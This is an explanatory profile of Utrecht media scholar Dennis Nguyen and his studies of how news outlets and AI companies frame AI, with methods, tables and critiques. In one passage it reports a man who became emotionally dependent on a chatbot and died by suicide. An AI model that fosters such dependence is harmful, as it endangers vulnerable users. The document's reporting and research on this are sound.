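# Dennis Nguyen, media scholar of data and AI at Utrecht University

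## Who is Dennis Nguyen, and what does he do at Utrecht University?

Dennis Nguyen is Assistant Professor of Digital Literacy and Digital Methods in the Department of Media and Culture Studies at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. He studies how journalists, companies and ordinary people make sense of data-driven technology, especially artificial intelligence. Two other scholars have similar names. Dong Nguyen is a computer scientist at the same university, and Dang Nguyen also writes about AI and media.

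Nguyen is also AI Methods Lead at the Inclusive AI Lab, a Senior Researcher at the Data School and an affiliate of the Future Literacies Lab, according to his Utrecht University profile.

The Data School, which lists Nguyen simply as "Researcher", works closest to government. It says it investigates how big data and AI affect citizenship and democracy and how public administration is changing. Its staff also produce training courses, impact assessments and audits for organisations that want to use data responsibly. The school also works on subjects other than technology. In 2025 it and the researcher Diantha Vliet studied how Dutch news media represent Asians, and the team presented its findings on 26 June at the Netherlands' National Congress Against Discrimination and Racism. Nguyen gave a talk on that subject at the congress the same day, according to Utrecht University's record of his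 talks.

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist and Professor of Inclusive AI Cultures, co-founded the Inclusive AI Lab, which Utrecht University calls "a Global South driven tech initiative" (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). In its description of *The Inclusive AI Podcast*, the lab says it aims for AI that bridges North and South, with data, tools and services that work for everyone. According to Utrecht University's *Inclusive AI* page, Arora and Laura Herman, head of AI research at the software company Adobe, jointly lead a consortium whose partners include the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch and the accountancy firm KPMG.

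The Future Literacies Lab is apparently short for the *Futures + Literacies + Methods Lab*, which was founded by Annette Markham, Professor of Media Literacies and Public Engagement, according to her Utrecht University profile. Its members use classroom exercises, public events and art projects to get people thinking critically about how AI affects their lives, according to the lab's page on the university's website.

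### What he studies

Nguyen's summary of his current research begins with "public epistemologies of artificial intelligence and datafication". Both terms are less forbidding than they look.

Datafication is the process of turning more and more of social life into data that organisations collect, analyse and act on. For example, when a commuter taps a card on a bus instead of buying a paper ticket with coins, the tap leaves a record of the stop and the minute. The bus company can pool millions of these records to redraw its timetable or decide which routes to close.

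Public epistemology is how a society comes to hold what it takes to be knowledge about a subject. Many people who have never studied machine learning are sure that chatbots will wipe out office jobs, or sure that they won't. Their conviction came from sources such as a headline, a colleague's story, a company's advertisement or a film. A researcher of public epistemology studies which of these sources influenced people and who was in a position to shape them, which is a separate question from whether the belief is true.

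Nguyen has studied news framing more than any other part of that process. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to emphasise in a news story. Suppose a hospital buys software to analyse X-rays. One reporter might lead with the shorter waiting list, and another with who is responsible for a missed tumour. Both stories may be accurate, but their readers come away with different ideas of what medical AI is. When the same focus recurs across many stories, researchers call it an emphasis frame.

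An older Utrecht University profile listed the framing of data-driven technologies first among Nguyen's interests. Public epistemology is a broader idea than framing and harder to study. Researchers can find frames by reading newspapers, but they have to study people directly to find out what they believe. Nguyen's papers since 2025 include studies of students, educators and chatbot users as well as of news.

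### Education and the first Utrecht post

Nguyen earned a Magister Artium, the traditional German humanities degree roughly equal to a master's, at the University of Münster. He majored in communication sciences and minored in English and history. He also completed an MA in Applied Communication at Coventry University in England, and then a PhD in Media, Culture & Society at the University of Hull. In his thesis he analysed political communication in online public spheres, where people argue about matters of common concern, focusing mainly on arguments that cross national borders. Outside the university he has worked in consultancy, journalism and public relations.

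From 2015 to 2022, Nguyen worked at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, which trains students for professions and is separate from Utrecht University, the research university where he works now. At HU he was a senior lecturer, researcher and graduation coordinator on the bachelor's programme in Creative Business (formerly International Communication and Media) and the master's programme in Data-Driven Design.

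### The Eurozone crisis as an online argument

His early research, which had little to do with AI, included the book *Europe, the Crisis, and the Internet* (Nguyen, 2017). It examined what people wrote online about the Eurozone crisis at its height, between 2011 and 2013, when Greece and several other euro countries needed rescue loans and had to accept harsh budget cuts in return. The book very probably grew out of his doctorate, since its subject matches that of his thesis and, according to Utrecht University, the University of Hull funded a project with the same title.

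The book is a web sphere analysis. A web sphere is the set of web pages, across many sites, that deal with one event or theme during a given period. A newspaper report, a party's statement and a blogger's reply all belong to the crisis web sphere if they are about the crisis. The researcher gathers such pages and then works out who is speaking, how the pages relate to one another and what the speakers are arguing over.

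*Analysing transnational web spheres* (Nguyen, 2016) had already set out his method, which combined close reading with counting. He looked at how digital technology changes political communication, how the web sphere is structured, and whether discussions stayed national or crossed borders. The last question was awkward for the euro, because countries share the currency while most newspapers and elections are national. A German and a Greek could follow the same bailout through two entirely separate debates.

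In the book, Nguyen concluded that economic upheaval had set off a chain of overlapping political and cultural conflicts rather than a single crisis. These conflicts produced a transnational online public sphere that was lively but very unstable. Nguyen described the relation between convergence and fragmentation in it as ambiguous, meaning that people in different countries argued about the same thing, but the arguing also drove them apart.

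That finding is about the people who published the views studied in the book, who were media and political professionals and individuals with opinions strong enough to post on a blog or social media. Readers who followed the crisis without posting anything left nothing to analyse. Any study of news about AI has the same gap between what some people publish and what others believe.

Nguyen's other early work covered similar subjects. In 2016 Palgrave Macmillan published *The Digital Transformation of the Public Sphere*, which he edited with Athina Karatzogianni and Elisa Serafinelli. The publisher then described his field as transnational political discourse "in conflict and crisis situations". He and Ioanna Ferra wrote about Twitter hashtags during the European migration crisis, and he wrote with Nicolle Lamerichs and others about the American alt-right's memes of male politicians.

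### The move to data and AI

Utrecht University's list of his publications shows the change of subject. No title up to 2018 mentions data or AI. The eight entries for 2020 include chapters on Instagram pictures of Idomeni, the refugee camp on Greece's northern border, and on the hashtags of the Brexit and Catalan referendums, but also an article on datafication in the COVID-19 pandemic. All four of his publications from 2022 concern data-driven technology.

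His talks shifted to data a little sooner. In 2018 he was still speaking about false news during the refugee crisis. In September 2019 he spoke on the ethics of data-driven design at EuroIA, a conference for designers of digital information, and that December he organised an event called "Who Owns Your Data?".

His teaching may explain the timing. An alumnus's account on the *Master Data-driven Design* page of HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht suggests that the programme took in its first students in 2018–19, and Nguyen was among the staff who wrote about building and teaching it. He seems to have taught designers to handle data before he published much about data himself. The pandemic then gave him an urgent case to study. At some point, NWO, the Dutch Research Council, also funded a project of his on how users perceive risk, with advice on good practice for organisations that rely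 on data.

Nguyen's work on AI is closer to his earlier work on the Eurozone than the titles suggest. In the Eurozone work, he asked how a public comes to understand, through debate, something large and confusing that few of its members can inspect for themselves. AI fits that description at least as well as sovereign debt does. He still lists crisis discourses among his interests and has continued to publish about the pandemic and the climate in Dutch news. In 2024, he and his co-authors published a study of pro-Trump disinformation on Twitter after the terrorist attacks of 2017.

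### Erik Hekman and other collaborators

Nguyen wrote several of his AI papers with Erik Hekman, a researcher at HU whom he worked with during his years there. They published four works together from 2020 to 2024. Hekman apparently now coordinates the curriculum of the Data-Driven Design master's, where he also teaches data science, machine learning and AI.

Two of these are about design. In *Data-Driven UX Design* (2020), Smits, Nguyen and colleagues, including Hekman, described the new master's after two years of teaching and admitted that "critical thinking" had been hard to teach. In *Towards a Pattern Library for Algorithmic Affordances* (2022), Hekman, Nguyen and colleagues began a catalogue of controls that let people steer a recommendation system themselves. That paper also helps to date Nguyen's change of employer, since by March 2022 he listed his affiliation as Utrecht University,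 while Hekman listed HU.

The other two are studies of news about AI. One compares how an American newspaper and a Hong Kong newspaper portrayed China and the United States as rivals in AI, and the other maps the frames journalists use for AI more generally. Both were under way before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Nguyen presented a conference paper on the news framing of AI in June of that year, and the finished article is in a journal issue dated 2024.

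Nguyen has published nine times since 2023 with Karin van Es, who leads the humanities side of the Data School, which is more often than with Hekman. Their subjects include Dutch newspaper coverage of COVID-19, Netflix viewing, news recommendation systems and how ChatGPT's makers have it present itself. Since leaving HU, he has also co-authored a 2025 conference paper on trust in conversational agents (chatbots and voice assistants) with Rhied Al-Othmani, its lead author, who lectures on HU's Data-Driven Design master's.

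### Teaching

Nguyen mostly teaches digital and computational methods, to both humanities and data science students. Digital methods use the web and the traces people leave on it as research material. Computational methods add programming, so that researchers can sort or count far more texts than anyone could read. He co-coordinates the master's programme in New Media & Digital Culture. He also helped design the humanities courses in the Applied Data Science programme, where he coordinates the media courses and teaches Critical Data Mining of Media Culture and Personalisation of (Public) Media. On Utrecht University's *Academic staff* page for that programme, he appears next to Abdulhakim Qahtan, a computer scientist who works on data cleaning and algorithmic fairness, and Ellen Hamaker, a specialist in the statistics of change over time.

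Personalisation means giving each user a different selection, as a streaming service does on its home screen. This is awkward for a public broadcaster, which is supposed to offer variety and serve everybody, while a commercial service can focus on keeping people watching. Hekman, Nguyen and their colleagues asked students on two master's programmes, which combine data science, humanities and design, to create a recommendation system for public broadcasters' video services that respected public values. The students designed controls to help viewers choose better and encourage them to try programmes outside their usual taste. Several groups let viewers switch particular sources of data on or off, so that the system could, for example, ignore everything they watched last month. Hekman and colleagues looked for this feature elsewhere and found it in no commercial product or academic proposal.

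He also teaches methods outside the university's own programmes. At a winter school on digital methods in June 2023, he ran sessions over three days on researching news websites with the programming language Python. He also spoke there about data bias and why teaching such methods requires more than one discipline. A humanities student who reads newspaper articles very well may be unable to collect ten thousand of them, and a data science student who can collect them quickly still has to decide what they mean.

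In February 2024 he spoke about using data rights to teach data analysis. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds on them, so students can work with real records that they have a stake in. He and van Es studied Netflix viewing through "data donations", in which people give such records to researchers. In June 2025 he gave a conference talk that applied the same technique to how students "talk" to ChatGPT.

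## What did his studies find about AI in the news before ChatGPT?

In the decade before ChatGPT, AI went from an occasional science story to a regular subject of business and political news, and reporters wrote more and more about its harms. Nguyen traced this change in two studies that both covered the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the technology titles *Wired* and *Gizmodo*.

In the earlier study, *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed how AI was framed in 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021. They included an article if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared in its title or short description, or at least twice in its text. They then used software to sort the articles by vocabulary.

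### How the software sorted the articles

The researchers first reduced each article to its nouns, verbs and adjectives and merged variants, so that "robot" and "robots" counted as one word. They dropped words that appeared in fewer than five articles, which were too rare to form a pattern, and words that appeared in more than 40% of articles, which were too common to tell them apart.

Next they weighted the remaining words with a standard measure called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its usual form, the formula is:

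weight = mentions in the article × log(all articles ÷ articles containing the word)

Suppose 100 of the 3,098 articles contain "chess" and 1,000 contain "software". The logarithm is about 3.4 for "chess" and 1.1 for "software", so one mention of "chess" counts about three times as much as one of "software". An article that keeps mentioning chess is probably about chess, while many articles mention software in passing.

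The weights turn each article into a long list of numbers, which software can treat as a point in space. Articles with similar vocabulary lie close together. Nguyen and Hekman grouped them by k-means clustering, in which the researcher sets the number of groups and the software places that many centres among the points. The software assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher tries several numbers of groups and stops when adding another no longer makes the groups much tighter. Nguyen and Hekman chose 14 groups and used the ten top words in each to name it as an emphasis frame.

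Clustering is a poor way to find mentions of risk, which may take up only a sentence or two of an article, so they used the dictionary method, which counts a theme as present when a word from a prepared list appears. They read 180 articles and listed phrases that signalled one of four "data risks". Surveillance is the collection of people's data without their proper consent, signalled by words such as "privacy". Data bias is unfair treatment of some groups by automated systems ("discrimination", "racism", "sexism"). Cybersecurity covers criminals and hostile states using or attacking AI ("cyber-attack"). Information disorder is false or harmful information, whether people spread it by mistake or on purpose ("fake news", "misinformation").

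Two researchers then read 210 randomly chosen articles and recorded the main frame and any data risks in each. They agreed with the software on the frame 90% of the time, and about as often on the risks. Agreement among the two researchers and the software was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

That is a good score, but it only shows that the software sorted articles much as a person would, not that the groups are frames in the full sense. The 14 frames reflect what the articles were about more than how they presented it. The two differently framed stories about a hospital's X-ray software, for example, would probably both land in the healthcare group, since both are full of words like "patient" and "diagnosis". Nguyen and Hekman concede that their method is badly suited to detecting metaphors and other less obvious habits of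 writing.

### From a research subject to a political issue

| Frame | Articles | Some of its top words | Data risk named most often (share of the frame's articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in Culture | 691 | robot, show, fiction | Data bias (22%), cybersecurity (22%) |
| AI & Research | 564 | brain, quantum, science | Data bias (31%) |
| Automated Services & Products | 298 | app, assistant, voice | Surveillance (35%) |
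| AI & Governance | 294 | facial, government, privacy | Data bias (69%) |
| AI & Business | 236 | business, cloud, deal | Data bias (30%) |
| AI Technology Development | 179 | neural, network, chip | Cybersecurity (18%) |
| AI in Entertainment | 130 | film, movie, trailer | Data bias (21%) |
| AI, Public Discourse & Information Disorder | 113 | content, fake, news | Information disorder (58%) |
| China, International Politics & AI Competition | 112 | Chinese, government, trade | Cybersecurity (55%), surveillance (55%) |
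| AI Weapons | 110 | military, drone, war | Data bias (55%) |
| AI & Healthcare | 101 | medical, cancer, patient | Surveillance (41%) |
| AI & Games | 100 | game, chess, poker | Cybersecurity (14%) |
| Automation of Labour | 93 | automation, job, economy | Data bias (40%) |
| Autonomous Vehicles & Robots | 77 | car, driving, vehicle | Cybersecurity (23%) |

The yearly number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and then fell. Articles also grew longer, from an average of 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020. Until about 2013, journalists mostly treated AI as a research subject or an idea from films and novels. After that, the number of articles using other frames grew quickly. The rivalry between the United States and China drew attention from around 2016, and the number of articles in the governance frame rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019.

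Of the articles, 54.9% mentioned at least one data risk, or about 1,701 articles (the paper prints 1,761, apparently an error). Data bias came up in 30% of all articles, surveillance in 24%, cybersecurity in 20% and information disorder in 9%.

Some of the links between frames and risks are partly built into the method. "Fake" and "news" helped to define the information disorder frame, and "fake news" is also on the list of risk phrases, so a strong link was almost guaranteed. More surprisingly, over half of the articles about military AI were counted as raising data bias, far more than were counted as raising cybersecurity. This may be due to the word list, because people who debate autonomous weapons also use "discrimination" to mean telling soldiers from civilians.

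Nguyen and Hekman observed that articles about research and new technology mentioned risks less often than articles about AI in use, perhaps because the downsides of an invention are hard to foresee before anyone sells it. Only 11% of their articles framed around technology development mentioned data bias, which supports this observation. The support is weaker for articles framed around research, since 31% mentioned it, about the same as in the whole sample.

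They also measured tone, using software that scores words by how close they are in meaning to a list of positive and negative words. Coverage became more critical over time. On average, the *New York Times* (−0.15) and the *Guardian* (−0.02) were a little more negative than *Wired* (0.08) and *Gizmodo* (0.32). These gaps are small compared with the spread within each outlet (standard deviations of 0.81 to 1.2). Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the two newspapers' left-leaning politics made them warier of technology companies. That may be right, but the sample included no right-leaning newspaper for comparison.

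A few reporters produced a large share of the coverage. The sample has 1,098 authors, a clear majority of them men, but Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles, first for *Wired* and later for the *New York Times*. Tom Simonite at *Wired* and George Dvorsky at *Gizmodo* were also prolific. The *Guardian* spread its AI stories more evenly among its writers, few of whom also published in the American outlets. The three American outlets are therefore less independent of one another than they look, and some apparent trends in the press may reflect changes in the reporting of a few specialists.

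### Naming a risk and explaining it

In *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, Nguyen (2023) counted words in 5,423 articles. He also closely read 400 articles, 100 for each data risk, because word counts cannot show whether a reader would learn anything about a risk. He started with 17,813 articles that mentioned AI or big data (the collection and analysis of data on an enormous scale) and kept those with a search term in the headline or at least three times in the text. In a check of 250 articles, about 85% were mainly about AI or big data.

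This time he found themes with latent Dirichlet allocation, a form of topic modelling that treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. An article about a biased hospital algorithm can be part healthcare and part politics, whereas k-means would have to put it in one group. The researcher still has to choose the number of topics, so Nguyen tried every number from 2 to 20 and took 12, which scored best on a measure of how closely the words in a topic are related. Two researchers labelled the topics separately and then compared their labels.

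Politics was the largest theme, at 36% of articles, followed by research (25%), AI and data in society (22%), and platforms and products (16%). The political share grew from 2016 onwards.

The dictionary count found mentions of data risks in 47% of AI articles and 46% of big data articles. Surveillance appeared in about 30% of the big data articles but 20% of the AI ones. Data bias was more common in AI articles (20%, against about 16%). Nguyen's explanation is that people worried about big data because organisations were collecting so much of it, and about AI once organisations began using it to make decisions about people.

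These percentages are probably somewhat too high. When Nguyen checked the dictionary's results by hand, about 15% of the hits were not directly related to AI or big data. For example, an article about a technology company might mention racism in an unrelated paragraph. If every such hit were the only one in its article, the 47% would fall to about 40%. But the dictionary also misses risks that journalists described in words not on its list.

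The close reading showed that many articles named a risk, especially to privacy, without explaining it. Even articles about privacy scandals were often vague about what had happened to the people whose data a company took, though they were more specific when a government was spying. The most concrete harms to ordinary users that journalists mentioned were targeted advertising and manipulation on social media. Nguyen thinks the vagueness is partly due to the subject itself, since the consequences of losing one's data are hard to predict and the person affected may not notice them.

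Reporters had more concrete examples of data bias to cite, such as face recognition that fails on Black faces, hiring software that repeats old prejudices against women, and police cameras in Detroit. Some also described AI as a remedy for human prejudice in hiring. But Nguyen found that reporters generally presented bias as a problem for minorities rather than for everyone. Cybersecurity stories often dealt with attacks involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but they were also the most likely to give readers practical advice, such as how to choose a password manager.

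Nguyen was most sceptical about the reporting on information disorder. Several articles called it a threat to democracy, but journalists often gave little evidence of how much fake news affects voting. He points out that news organisations have a stake in the matter because they depend on social media platforms and also compete with them.

Nguyen reports that many of the 400 articles only mentioned a risk in passing, but he gives no figure. The 47% is therefore the share of AI articles that mention a risk at all, and the share that would help a reader understand one must be a good deal smaller.

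### Why the two sets of figures differ

The two studies' findings may appear to conflict. In the 14-frame study, coverage of AI peaked in 2018 and 55% of articles named a data risk. In the 2023 study, coverage peaked in 2021 and 47% of articles named one.

The mix of outlets is very different, however. The *Guardian* supplied about 40% of the articles in the 14-frame study and 5% in the 2023 study, while the *New York Times* went from about 15% to 57%. The selection rules can't explain this. The 2023 rule was stricter, requiring three mentions in the text instead of two, yet it produced 2,229 *New York Times* articles on AI, compared with 454 under the looser rule. The number of *Guardian* articles fell from 1,249 to 111. The two searches must have covered very different parts of the newspapers' archives, so the differences in peak year and risk share may have nothing to do with changes in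 journalism.

The results that appear in both studies deserve more trust. Coverage grew sharply by the middle of the decade and became more political soon after. The four data risks also rank in the same order for AI in both studies: data bias just ahead of surveillance, then cybersecurity, with information disorder well behind.

### Harms that were not on the list

The four data risks were drawn from news coverage, so they are harms that journalists were already reporting in those terms. A story about a driverless car that killed a pedestrian, or a factory that replaced its workers, counted as naming no data risk unless it also used a word such as "privacy" or "discrimination". The same applied to stories about warnings that people could lose control of AI or that it could wipe out humanity, such as those the physicist Stephen Hawking gave during the years both studies cover.

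Nguyen and Hekman discuss work by the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who paired the hope of dominance through AI with the fear of a machine uprising. But Nguyen and Hekman made no category for that fear, so their figures don't measure how common coverage of loss of control or extinction was, or whether it was growing. Nguyen says his list is incomplete and names the digital divide (unequal access to technology), cyberbullying and social media addiction as missing.

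Researchers who started with a broader list of risks than Nguyen's, or with no list, have since found other risks, mostly in news coverage published after ChatGPT's release. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an OpenAI model to identify the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these harms into seven categories from a repository that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. In American outlets, the largest category was social, economic and environmental harm, at 37% of articles, which has no real counterpart among Nguyen's four categories.

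Their category for AI safety and system failures reached 20% in American outlets, but it includes both extinction and ordinary malfunctions. In this category, right-leaning outlets wrote more about catastrophe and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about chatbots with weak safeguards. The share of coverage about extinction and loss of control was therefore at most about 20%, and could be far lower.

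In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) used topic modelling and close reading to study 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles, nearly all from 2019 to 2024. One of the six main storylines they found sets AI against humans, and part of it concerns "risks of extinction", either because people lose control of AI or because companies and states race each other to build it. The storyline was about equally prominent in both languages. The articles date from both before and after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how much of this coverage a reader would have seen in 2015.

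### Beyond American and British news

Three of the four outlets Nguyen studied are American and the fourth is British. Both papers acknowledge this limit, which matters most for coverage of China, since these outlets usually mentioned China alongside hacking and spying. A Chinese newspaper might well cover it differently.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, compared how the *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, portrayed the contest between the United States and China for leadership in AI. They analysed 3,055 articles, partly by hand and partly with a dictionary combined with named entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

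The two newspapers had similar ideas of what AI could do and how many uses it had, but they differed over risk and conflict. The *Washington Post* was more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Nguyen and Hekman argue that the coverage differed because each newspaper belongs to a different "discourse culture" and gives a global technology a local meaning.

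Culture is a plausible explanation, but one newspaper on each side is weak evidence for it. The *South China Morning Post* publishes in English from Hong Kong, so its coverage may differ from what people on the mainland read in Chinese. Ownership may matter too. The Chinese technology company Alibaba bought the newspaper in 2016, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos bought the *Washington Post* in 2013. Still, the comparison shows that not all newspapers share the worried tone of the American and British outlets when they cover AI.

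The choice of metaphor could have consequences. *Mainframes*, a study by the Georgetown University think tank CSET of how writers frame AI, warns that arms race dynamics may discourage cooperation and make miscalculation more likely. It also argues that public perceptions of AI influence national leaders' decisions.

Most countries will buy much of their technology from one side or the other in this race rather than compete in it. *(Pragmatic) collaboration for progress or threat to autonomy?* (Nguyen, Wang and Mutsvairo, 2024) examines how news media in Nigeria and Ghana portray China's role in digital technology generally, not only AI. Western media tend to describe Chinese projects in Africa as exploitation or as support for autocrats, and often leave Africans out of the story. Nguyen and his co-authors consider the charge of neo-colonialism exaggerated and write that African views of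 China cover both benefits and risks.

However, local news can still reflect outside influence. In allAfrica's *Hype and Western Values Are Shaping AI Reporting in Africa*, another group of media researchers describe how they analyzed 724 articles about AI from 26 English-speaking African countries, published in 2022 and 2023. They concluded that much of the framing came from outside Africa.

Nguyen has since turned the concern behind these comparisons into a programme he calls "cosmopolitan critical data studies". Critical data studies examines the ethical problems and social harms of datafication and automation. His chapter on the cosmopolitan version opens *Technology, Power and Society* (2025), a volume he edited with Jing Zeng and Bruce Mutsvairo that focuses on places researchers have neglected. According to Sack's page for the book, its questions include how visions of AI differ between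 political cultures and how researchers can study a global trend together with its local forms.

The chapter's subtitle is "a research agenda and its methodological challenges", and his earlier work illustrates one such challenge. He and Hekman drew their first list of risk words from 180 articles in English. A researcher who translated that list and ran it on newspapers in Lagos or Shenzhen would learn how often journalists there mention the risks that worried American and British journalists, but would have to start again by reading local articles to find out what worries the journalists there.

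## How does he think the news and AI companies talk about chatbots?

Nguyen thinks that AI companies present chatbots as friendly, almost human helpers, and that this may lead people to trust them too much. He is less critical of journalists. In news coverage since ChatGPT's release, he has found that few articles describe chatbots as having minds, and that some of those do so mockingly.

### ChatGPT's self-portraits

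His case against the companies rests mainly on an experiment with ChatGPT. In *Your friendly AI assistant*, van Es and Nguyen (2024) prompted it to draw itself, using separate paid accounts in case the results were tailored to the user. They began in April 2024 with "Create an image of yourself". After 18 images, ChatGPT stopped drawing for that prompt and returned a message that it had no physical form, so they reworded the request and collected 22 more. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May, van Es returned to the first prompt and collected the last ten.

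Of the 50 images, 41 showed a human-like figure. Three showed little more than a brain, and six showed a software interface, a data display or an abstract symbol. One smiling robot sat at a desk, wearing a grey hoodie and a wristwatch. Several figures looked like women. Researchers had already found glowing brains, blue light and white robots in stock pictures of AI, but the friendliness seemed more specific to ChatGPT. Its robots had expressive eyes and often sat among books, and the 58 written replies used words like "helpful" and "approachable". Van Es and Nguyen object to one reply that ended "I hope you like it!" because software can't hope.

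Van Es and Nguyen worry that picturing a chatbot as a smiling helper hides how the product works and what happens to the personal data people type into it. Users may also overrate its abilities or mistake it for a companion. Their gravest example is a man with mental health problems who became emotionally dependent on a chatbot and died by suicide. That harm arose from conversations, so it is weak evidence about the effects of pictures. Van Es and Nguyen say these effects need further testing.

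It is also unclear how much of this OpenAI is responsible for. ChatGPT passed a written description to DALL-E, an image generator that OpenAI had trained on captioned pictures. Van Es and Nguyen accept that the robots may simply resemble the pictures of chatbots already on the internet. They suspect, but cannot confirm, that the sudden refusals reflect a rule set by the company. The prompt matters too, because asking for a picture of "yourself" suggests that there is a self to draw. ChatGPT's use of "I" is better evidence of a design decision, because it appears throughout the replies whatever the picture shows.

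The article objects even to critics' use of "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, because the word implies that the system perceives things. But the article itself uses similar language at one point, when it describes ChatGPT as "programmed to understand its role".

They also think talk of superhuman AI distracts from the harms of automation today. They see companies with money at stake as the main source of exaggerated claims, and think experts who estimate when such AI will arrive add to the hype. The article offers no evidence that attention to one concern reduces attention to the other. Whether a claim is exaggerated also depends on what AI can do, which has changed a great deal since 2024.

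### How often journalists give a chatbot a mind

In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) looked for similar language in the press. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America published between 2022 and 2024. They focused mainly on articles about large language models (LLMs), the systems trained on text that power chatbots.

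They distinguished two kinds of framing. "ChatGPT wrote the essay" is agentic framing, because it presents the software as doing the work, whereas "A student used ChatGPT to write an essay" presents the student as doing it. "ChatGPT knew what the teacher wanted" goes further and is mentalistic framing, because it credits the software with knowledge.

| Articles | Number | Share of LLM articles | Share of all articles |
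|---|---|---|---|
| About AI | 18,032 | – | 100% |
| Centred on LLMs | 1,631 | 100% | 9.0% |
| With agentic framing | 742 | 45.5% | 4.1% |
| With mentalistic framing | 144 | 8.8% | 0.8% |

To get these numbers, Nguyen and Wischnewski used software to pick out the articles centred on LLMs. A grammar parser then found 2,188 sentences in which an LLM was the subject. The researchers coded these by hand, using a published dictionary of words about minds to identify the mentalistic ones. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between coders, was 0.76 for agentic framing and 0.78 for mentalistic framing. Both values are acceptable but slightly lower than in the 14-frame study.

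Nearly half of the LLM articles described a chatbot as doing something, and about one in eleven described it as having a mind. None described it as having emotions. The 0.8% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers checked only the LLM articles for this kind of wording. An article about AI in general that called it a thinking machine would not have counted toward the 144. A search limited to grammatical subjects would also miss a phrase like "a program with a mind of its own".

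Mentalistic framing was more common than expected in the *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP. There was no sign of a difference between regions (p = 0.75, meaning chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about three times in four). But the sample of 144 articles from 15 outlets averaged fewer than ten per outlet, so a handful of articles could change the ranking of outlets, and only a large regional difference would have been detectable.

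A business-minded view of AI dominated in every region, but there were modest differences in what outlets covered. European outlets gave more space to politics, governance and risk, Asian outlets to education and business uses, and North American outlets to culture and technical infrastructure. If the test covered all 18,032 articles, the reported result works out to a Cramér's V of about 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

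Nguyen and Wischnewski argue that human-like wording serves several purposes. A reporter who writes that a new model "understands" its users may be repeating the company's sales pitch. Another may write that a chatbot "thought" a question was about cricket because an accurate description would take a paragraph. A third may call chatbots "bullshitters", one of the hostile uses the study found. The insult also treats the software as a kind of person, so a simple count of human-like words would group it with the sales pitch.

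Only 6.19% of the 2,188 sentences, or about 135, explicitly denied that an LLM could act or think. Most of the articles had never claimed that the chatbot had a mind, so the lack of denials doesn't show that they were uncritical.

This position is more relaxed than the one Nguyen took with van Es in 2024, and others have come to a similar view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, warns that misleading metaphors can leave people without the concepts they need to understand the technology, but concludes that writers needn't remove every mentalistic term. It discusses alternatives such as comparing LLMs to institutions like libraries, which make other people's knowledge available.

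In a master's thesis at Utrecht, *Tracing the Humanisation of AI*, de Haan (2025) compared 3.4 million tweets with 23,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024 and found markedly more human-like language about ChatGPT on Twitter. Gendered pronouns for ChatGPT were mostly male, even though several of its self-portraits had looked female. De Haan's definition of "agentic" was broader than Nguyen and Wischnewski's and included words for thought and emotion, so the rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable. The findings suggest that a reader who thinks of ChatGPT as "he" may have picked that up from other users rather than from a newspaper.

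### Were newspapers hyping AI?

A newspaper can avoid describing the technology in human terms and still oversell it. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) tested whether newspapers oversell it, using 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, so the sample ends five months before ChatGPT came out.

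They defined hype as growing coverage that contained grandiose promises, such as comparisons of AI with fire or electricity. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, including the benefits and costs it mentioned and whom it quoted. They also noted whether the people quoted were "invested", meaning they were developing or selling the AI product under discussion. University researchers counted as invested if the product was their own.

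| Group of articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| Quoting only invested people | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoting invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoting no invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |

Most articles contained no hype. Any hype was often limited to a sentence or two linked to someone developing the product. Disappointment was more common, as in a *New York Times* article about how little had come of the grand plans for IBM's Watson system. Over half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and usually as a target of criticism.

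Vicsek and colleagues call this tone cautious, which fairly describes the language. The articles were still slightly favourable on balance, mostly because the *Wall Street Journal* supplied almost half of them. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead drawbacks by only 42% to 40%.

Before ChatGPT arrived, some journalists told readers to expect small, gradual improvements, which in hindsight underestimated what was coming. The study measured how excited the coverage was but didn't check which predictions came true.

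The gap between 71% and 12% in the table doesn't prove that the choice of sources causes the tone. A report on a product launch will naturally quote the company and list what the product can do, while a reporter covering a scandal may find no developer willing to talk. Some reporters also added criticism of their own, so 38% of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only invested people still emphasised costs. At the *Wall Street Journal*, only 7% did.

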